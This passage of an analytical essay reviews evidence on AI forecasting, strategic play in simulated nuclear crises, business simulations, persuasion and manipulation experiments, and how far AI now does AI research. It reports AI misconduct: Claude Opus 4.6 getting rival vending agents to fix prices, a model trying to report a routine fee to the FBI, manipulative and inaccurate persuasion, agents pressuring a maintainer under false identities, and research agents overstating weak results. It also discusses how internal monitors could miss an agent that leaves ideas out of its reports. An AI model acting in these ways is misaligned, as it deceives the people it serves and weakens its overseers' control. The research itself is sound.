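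Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are a harsher test because the other bettors want to win. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. Luck could produce a gain this large, which amounts to doubling the money a little under 16 times. If a million people each bet $35 on a fair coin toss and kept staking all their winnings for 16 tosses, about 15 of them would end up with $2.3 million. Millions of people use these markets, and reporters seek out the biggest winners. The company FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 from June. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, and accepts that this alone could be luck. The author believes the claim partly because the founder's company reported similar success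 on prediction markets. Nobody has published an independent audit of these gains.

Planning also requires forecasts of what would happen if somebody took a certain action, such as funding one battery programme instead of another. The tournaments mostly leave these out. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts there thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

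Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose governments usually ban a technology after early signs that it is dangerous. A forecaster may correctly predict more accidents if a government imposes a ban, because the ban would be a sign of danger. A minister who concluded that bans cause accidents would make the wrong decision.

Long-range forecasts are harder to check. FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. People will have to wait 14 years to find out whether infections halved, and even then one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 7% was a good estimate.

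### The forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and the results of 2026 do not refute this. One would expect parity if people were already close to the limit of accuracy and AI had now reached it. The Metaculus Cup is the best evidence that AI can outperform people, but it was a single tournament and its questions were not all geopolitical.

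The prediction still looks much less safe than it did. AI systems went from clearly worse than the best people to roughly equal within about a year, and the results show no sign that they have stopped improving. A fair test would give AI systems and trained teams the same geopolitical questions and deadlines, and allow the teams only simple software. Limiting the teams' software is becoming difficult because top human forecasters already use AI in their research.

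AI forecasting could affect who has power even if it never becomes more accurate than the best human forecasters. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few officials consult one. An AI forecast takes minutes. If everyone can buy such forecasts, they may improve public decisions without giving anyone an advantage. A founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are currently the quickest to buy (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

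### Negotiations and simulated crises

Unlike a forecaster, a strategist has to deal with people who react. Researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to study this, because players must make alliances and can break them. In 2022 Meta's CICERO scored more than twice the average of its human opponents over 40 online games. It combined a language model with a separate planning program built for Diplomacy, so its results are weak evidence about today's general-purpose models.

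More recent tournaments have mostly set AI systems against one another. In 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by human entrants. Warm agents generally did better, as warm human negotiators often do. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) recorded nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when others took advantage of them.

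*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) moved from these simple games to simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without notifying the opponent.

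Each model played one game against a copy of itself. In the other 18 games, the winner depended heavily on whether there was a deadline.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply as defeat approached. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back.

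The models predicted each other fairly well for most of the game. These failures came when an opponent changed its behaviour as the most was at stake, and had little to do with chaos. More precise information about GPT-5.2's past moves would have made Claude more confident in the wrong answer. An AI system that had studied a government for years could make the same mistake in the first real emergency.

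The results come from few games. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would still have fallen in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Payne also points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused the change. No people played, so the games compare the models only with each other. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior changed easily with how the researchers described the scenario, but those models are now several generations old.

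Skilled play also did not mean good judgement. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. Each model could win games, but a country that followed its advice in every crisis would probably end up in a nuclear war eventually.

### Running a business for months

Business simulations test whether an AI system can stick to a plan. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock, price and keep profitable for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely, and in one run it tried to report a routine daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

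A real shop proved harder to run in *Project Vend* (2025), where Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small one in its San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into giving discounts, though they were not trying to put it out of business. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and the shop lost money.

Later models have done much better in the simulation, partly by less honest means. Andon Labs, which developed *Vending-Bench*, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded AI systems running rival vending machines to fix prices. This took strategic skill, but human competitors might have refused or told a regulator.

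METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a model fails half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Barak and Edelman are concerned that long tasks offer too little feedback, but these results show that this has not stopped progress on tasks of a day or two. A plan of ten such tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, would work only about once in 1,000 attempts if every task had to succeed the first time, but a system that noticed its failures and tried again could do far better. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems, and few include an opponent trying to make the system fail.

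### The missing test

No published test measures sustained success against competent opponents in the real world. Prediction markets come closest, since they involve real money and opponents who want to win it. But a trader only has to predict events, not cause them, and can skip any question that looks too hard, while a chief executive or a government has to deal with whatever happens.

A more direct test could be based on Barak and Edelman's two firms. Investors could give the same capital to pairs of companies in the same market, one run by AI and the other by people with AI tools, and compare them after five years. Because luck affects companies so much, even if the AI-run company had a 60% chance of doing better in each pair, the investors would need about 200 pairs for a good chance of detecting the difference. The AI systems in the experiment would also be several generations out of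 date by the end.

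## How well AI systems persuade and manipulate people

An AI system that could not run a company for five years might still influence technology by persuading the people who run companies. Researchers have measured persuasion far more thoroughly than strategic skill because persuasion is easier to test. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI system for a few minutes. Researchers report the average change in rating, which does not translate directly into votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 has become less hostile to the policy but would probably still vote against it.

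### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

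Opinion shifted by 8.3 points when the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they told them to focus on facts and evidence. The other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, were less effective than focusing on facts and evidence. Giving the models personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by exploiting such information.

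In two British experiments, a conversation with an AI model was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The British experiments were much larger, so they are better evidence that conversation helps. Both teams found little benefit from tailoring.

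Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. The companies with the largest models therefore cannot count on being the only ones with persuasive AI.

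Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of more than 466,000 claims as accurate. But the newer version of GPT-4o was only 62% accurate when told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. It made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than one inaccurate claim.

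The inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. David Rand, a co-author, explained that a model that needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and start using worse ones (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

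### Voters before elections

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, and their support for its candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025). About a third of the effect remained a month later. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

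Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' national elections in 2025. According to Science News, people who talked to a chatbot promoting a candidate they liked less moved about 10 points towards that candidate. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs (Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). Most Americans had known about Trump for years, but probably few had thought much about psychedelics. If familiarity explains the difference, AI could influence technology policy more than presidential elections, since most people have no settled opinion on questions such as which kind of battery research deserves public money.

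The American conversations rarely changed how people planned to vote. They improved people's opinion of the opposing candidate without lowering their opinion of their own. The chatbots were mostly accurate, but those promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A person who asks a chatbot an ordinary question about the news may be less guarded.

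### Debaters and canvassers

None of these results shows whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this directly in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). They matched 6,923 people with AI or human persuaders for text conversations and did not tell them which. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued about ten British policy issues, and the researchers compared the results with those of a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

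The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people who competed over four rounds. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

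| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, shifted opinion by about 13 points. No individual person did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

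Forty-three of the debaters had eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had swayed the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and made about 50% more claims, but their results improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

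The AI systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to about the debaters' speed and message length. The debaters had written about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI systems had written 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

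The contest therefore depended heavily on how fast each side could write. The researchers had disabled pasting to keep AI-generated text out, so the debaters had to type everything during the conversation. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might have done better. The experiments are strong evidence that AI is more persuasive than experts in live text chat, but they do not show that it understands people better than experts do.

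A fourth experiment tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. But the sums were small, and canvassers normally work face to face, where their manner and appearance may help them.

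Most of the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People who had talked to AI about Save the Children were no more generous four and a half months later than those who had talked to a canvasser.

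### When persuasion becomes manipulation

The experiments on facts and evidence fall somewhere between honest persuasion and manipulation. The models mostly gave relevant and accurate reasons, which people were free to consider. But listeners seldom noticed when a model got something wrong, so they could end up with a false belief even if the model did not intend to deceive them. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate.

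In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured manipulation directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They checked an AI model's replies for eight warning signs of manipulation, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency.

Researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to try to influence participants' views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one version, they told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to the model. Participants could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or donating some of their bonus to a charity. The petitions and charities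 were fictitious, but participants did not know that until afterwards.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies showed at least one of the warning signs when the researchers had asked it to manipulate people, and 8.8% did when they had not. Yet the two versions changed opinions about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. Asking for manipulation made more difference on some other topics, such as supplements, where it made the model better at reversing people's preferences. But on that topic, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held.

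More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. People who had encountered appeals to fear or guilt were slightly less likely to be persuaded. This could mean that such appeals put people off, or that the model used them on people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues could not separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of ordinary arguments in the same conversation. Google was testing its own model, but it published unflattering results, including that the model sometimes used manipulative techniques without being told to.

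An AI system can also mislead people about its purpose while saying only true things. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested how much this matters by adapting the 2025 British experiments (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They had 1,500 British adults each talk to a newer model, a version of GPT-5.6, about one of 60 issues on which the earlier models had been especially persuasive. They instructed the model to argue with facts and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

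The opinions of participants who saw no notice about the chatbot shifted by 12.6 points, while those of participants who saw a prominent label saying it was AI shifted by 13.1 points, a difference too small to matter. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to AI, so the label added almost no new information. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, and their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points.

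This was only a partial replication. The study had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, so some of the 12.6 points may come from other causes, such as people answering the same questions twice. But the researchers assigned people to the three groups at random, so the instructions almost certainly caused the drop. The drop fits older psychology research that found people resist influence more when they recognise the attempt. Those who saw the instructions argued back more and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

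We cannot conclude that half of the original effect was manipulation, because people who learn about a hidden motive may also reject good arguments. But knowing the motive did clearly help people resist. Since 2 August 2026, European law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators should also make campaigns disclose their chatbots' goals. Such a rule would help against a campaign that obeys the law, but not against an AI system with a goal its own developer does not know about.

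### Scarce attention and rival messages

Researchers who doubt that AI will sway elections point out that even very persuasive messages have to reach people. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) review the national elections of 2024 and conclude that AI had much less influence than many commentators had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They argue that this is partly because a new technology does not quickly change how people find information and decide whom to trust.

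Field research on campaigns supports this caution. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 experiments in real American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate voters chose in general elections. Those voters could shut the door or throw away the leaflet, and they also heard from the other side, whereas researchers in the AI experiments paid people to read one side's arguments for about ten minutes.

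A campaign's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters its AI system reaches. If the system talks to 10% of voters, shifts their opinions by 4 points, and half of that shift lasts until election day, average opinion across all voters moves by 0.2 points (0.10 × 4 × 0.5). If it talks to 60% of voters, the shift is 1.2 points. Even if every point of opinion became a point of vote share, which is a generous assumption, the first campaign could overturn only a result closer than 50.2% to 49.8%, while the second could overturn a result of 51% to 49%.

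| Share of voters reached | Rival's reach | Share of the shift that lasts | Net movement in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | One half | 0.2 points |
| 60% | None | One half | 1.2 points |
| 60% | None | One seventh | 0.3 points |
| 60% | 50% | One half | 0.2 points |

The third row uses roughly the fraction of AI's effect that remained after ten months in the 2026 experiments. The last row assumes that a rival uses an equally persuasive system and that the two effects cancel out. A campaign could therefore reach 60% of voters and have no more influence than one that reached 10% unopposed.

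However, rivals may not be able to respond on equal terms. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that companies that supply persuasive AI could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Two campaigns might rent the same model and find that it refuses one side's requests more often than the other's. Small, freely available models would weaken the companies' influence, since a campaign could train one to argue its case.

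AI systems are also reaching more people. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn against mistaking the quiet elections of 2024 for lasting stability. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that by August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots to get information about elections. Campaigns reportedly also use AI to hold text conversations with voters. When people choose to consult a chatbot, it doesn't have to compete for their attention as a leaflet does, though most of these chatbots are not trying to persuade anyone.

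Such a chatbot can also talk to the same person many times. If a monthly conversation shifted someone by 4 points and half of the total shift faded before the next one, it would level off at 8 points just after each conversation and 4 points just before. Nobody knows whether later conversations would be as effective as the first. People might tire of the arguments or come to rely on the chatbot, as in Oberman's model of an adviser whose influence grows.

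Neither side has enough evidence to settle the disagreement. The experiments show what happens when people listen to the AI, while the election studies mostly cover a period when few people had long political conversations with it. A field experiment could offer a persuasive chatbot to randomly chosen voters, let them ignore it, and compare their votes with those of voters who weren't offered it. Until researchers do this on a large scale, claims that AI will decide elections depend on guesses about how many voters it will reach.

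### Persuading a few people instead of millions

The direction of technology usually depends on far fewer people than an election does. A handful of people may approve a research agency's programmes, and a company's board might have ten members. Most of the protections voters have against AI persuasion are weaker for these decision-makers.

AI systems are most persuasive when they can present a lot of information to somebody who is paying attention, and a good briefing requires the same conditions. A voter has little reason to spend fifteen minutes discussing battery research with a chatbot, but an official choosing between two battery programmes may ask for a long briefing and read all of it.

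It also matters less here than in elections if the effect of persuasion fades. A campaign's effect must last until voting day, but an official may sign a contract on the afternoon of the briefing. In the worked example of Arthur's model of competing technologies, persuading four early adopters to choose A instead of B in an otherwise evenly split market would put A eight adoptions ahead and raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 69%. A would keep that lead even if all four regretted their choice a month later.

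An AI system is more likely to change the outcome of a close vote if it can talk to several of the voters. Suppose a seven-person committee is about to reject a research programme by four votes to three, and an AI system talks to each of the four opponents. If each has an independent 48% chance of changing sides, as in the 2026 experiments, the system has a 93% chance of persuading at least one, which would reverse the decision. Officials would probably be harder to persuade than people in an online survey, but even if each had only a 10% chance of changing sides, the system would have about a 34% chance of success.

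The same 10% success rate would have much less effect on an electorate. If ten million people were about to reject a proposal by 51% to 49%, an AI system that talked to a tenth of the opponents would hold 510,000 conversations and win over 51,000 people. It would need to win over about twice as many to change the result.

Officials and executives have protections that most voters lack. They often know the subject, and they have staff and competitors who will point out a bad argument. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But even the better-informed participants were members of the public. A specialist who has worked on batteries for 20 years could probably check most of an AI system's claims, unless it made too many for anyone to check. Staff would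 also provide less protection if they used the same AI system to prepare their objections.

Trust could either reduce or increase AI's advantage in persuasion. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows. A minister may well trust a long-standing colleague more than a machine, but may also come to trust an AI system that has given good advice every day for two years.

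Researchers have studied AI influence on individual decision-makers much less than mass persuasion, because officials and executives are busy and hard to recruit, and their real decisions are often confidential. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents using false identities had pressured the maintainer of a real piece of software, who refused to comply. Experiments could show more reliably how often decision-makers refuse. Researchers could ask experienced officials to allocate a simulated research budget with the help of an AI adviser, and secretly instruct half of the advisers to favour one programme. If that programme won more often among officials with those advisers, the difference would measure the advisers' influence. Researchers could then test whether disclosing the instructions, or adding a second adviser, reduced it.

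### The persuasion half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. None of the experiments tested this prediction. Most measured opinions, and the rest involved small amounts of money. Giving 21 pence more to Save the Children costs the donor money but may not be against their interests, because many people are happy to give to charity, as Narayanan and Kapoor have argued about an earlier experiment of this kind. Researchers cannot ethically try to persuade people to ruin themselves, so the prediction may remain untested until a real case provides some evidence.

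Still, the results make the prediction less plausible. If trained people were already about as persuasive as anyone could be, AI should have tied with the debaters, but it clearly beat them even after they had been able to study its methods. A defender of the prediction could reply that the debaters had no software to help them. Teams with a searchable file of prepared arguments might close much of the gap, since AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly as the debaters did, but nobody has tested such teams.

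AI is already better than experts at changing people's opinions in text conversations, at least for a short time. That could give it a great deal of influence over technology. Even if people prove harder to persuade when they have a personal interest at stake, officials choosing between research programmes seldom have one.

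## Who decides the direction of AI research today

AI systems already do much of the work of developing new AI systems. AI research is therefore the most direct test of whether people still choose a technology's direction once machines help to make it. In 2026, leading AI companies published figures on how much of this work they had delegated to AI, and some tried to slow that work down.

### How much of the work AI does

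In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from start to finish after a general request from a person, who supervises the work. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, but no area the company measured had reached AL5.

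The word "leads" overstates the AI's authority at AL4, because a person still chooses the task. For example, an engineer might ask Claude why a training run keeps crashing, and Claude would diagnose the problem, fix it and run a test. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would also identify the problem and decide what work was needed. People would lose their say over the direction of research mainly in the step from AL4 to AL5, which Anthropic says it has not taken.

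Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal messages and documents. These records are incomplete, so if a manager redirects a project in conversation, the decision may not appear in them and the rating may overstate Claude's role. The rise since February is more convincing than the 26% itself, because such errors probably affected both measurements.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so agents put in about three quarters of the combined time. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed somebody to step in at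 least once. Hours are also a poor measure of value, since an agent can spend a whole day on an approach that an experienced researcher would have quickly rejected.

### Carrying out, proposing and choosing

A company can delegate the labour of research without delegating the decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff progress from doing the labour to making the decisions. New employees carry out tasks that others specify. With experience, they receive a goal and propose how to reach it. The most senior people choose which problems the company should work on.

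AI has gone furthest in carrying out tasks. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026. Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, and found the same division of labour among customers, who made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

OpenAI classified its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which ranges from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output. OpenAI says people set its priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

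However, the amount an agent writes about planning is a poor measure of its influence. Suppose an agent writes a million words of code and reports for three projects, then 500 words recommending which project to continue. Planning is about 0.05% of its output, but if the manager accepts the recommendation, it determines which project the agent works on next.

There is some evidence that AI is becoming good at small research choices. Anthropic compared the next step researchers took in their work with the step its models would have taken. According to the automated news site gentic.news, the best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If these figures are right, a researcher who could not tell which step was better would do well to accept the model's every time. But a next step may be only another check on a surprising result. Choosing a laboratory's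 main problem for the year is a long-term decision, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to have less of an advantage in decisions of that kind.

People also see only a small part of what the agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These checks could catch an agent trying to break into a server, but probably not one that left a promising idea out of its report, because nothing in the report would look dangerous.

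### Two research questions given to agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They chose two papers that were under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public, so an agent could search the web without finding the answers. They gave the agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as they would a conference submission.

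The agents did all the engineering without help, and the research directions they proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. But both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both finished with time left and had spent less than half of the $3,000.

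The agents also received good advice and failed to use it. Their instructions told them to have other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later noticed. In dozens of rounds of review, none of the AI reviewers recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing a better experiment.

These agents could propose and carry out research, but they could not judge which lines of work deserved to continue. OpenAI says its people still make that judgment, and the experiment makes the company's account more believable. The result also gives people a practical reason to stay in charge, since a laboratory that let such agents choose which work to continue would waste much of its computing power.

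The evidence is thin, though. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. Narayanan and Kapoor were among the researchers, and the result suits their view of AI as a normal technology. Repeating one project with a different company's model produced nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault in the original set-up less likely. But the main tests used Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger models and uses others only internally, so outsiders are testing systems that the companies' own researchers have already replaced.

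### A faster pace and less time to choose

An outside group has now looked at those internal models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after about 11 weeks of work with the company's data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised it. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

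METR mainly measured pace. On direction, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. That acceleration is compatible with the failures Kirgis and colleagues found, because an agent that cannot run a project can still save a researcher a great deal of time. METR did see signs, however, that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

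Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the company's progress had only doubled. They may have overestimated their productivity. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, since people find it hard to judge such effects. But the employees could be roughly right if they were much faster at some parts of the job and no faster at others.

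Suppose a project takes 100 days. Agents can help with 90 of them, and people need the other ten to make decisions and check results. If the agents do their part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and the human part grows from a tenth of the time to more than half. Doubling the agents' speed again would then save 4.5 days, while halving the time people spend would save five. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that it has already appeared at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint.

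This gives a company a growing reason to delegate the decisions that it has so far kept, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Nobody knows how soon this could lead to research without people. Benjamin Todd, a commentator quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and got something close to full automation by the end of 2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Extrapolating from a six-month rise is risky, especially if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how likely AI research was to become highly automated at all.

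Very few people direct AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which people keep control of direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. People would then keep control in the weak sense that some person's wishes still decide the direction of research, but at least 9,900 fewer people could object from inside the company.

Outsiders can barely check what is happening. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what had sped up Anthropic's AI development would give others a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His worry is reasonable, but METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had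 understated the acceleration, so a legislator relying on that report would have overestimated the time left to act.

### How people use AI outside the laboratories

The public has less influence over technology if AI distorts people's judgement. In the 2026 study *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often this might happen. They used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

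They looked for three kinds of harm. A conversation could distort someone's beliefs about reality, such as by confirming a baseless suspicion that others were persecuting them. It could replace the person's own values, as when Claude judged whether a partner was behaving badly and the person accepted that judgment. Or it could lead the person to act against their values, such as by sending an emotional message that Claude wrote and that they later felt was not really theirs.

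| Risk in the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|
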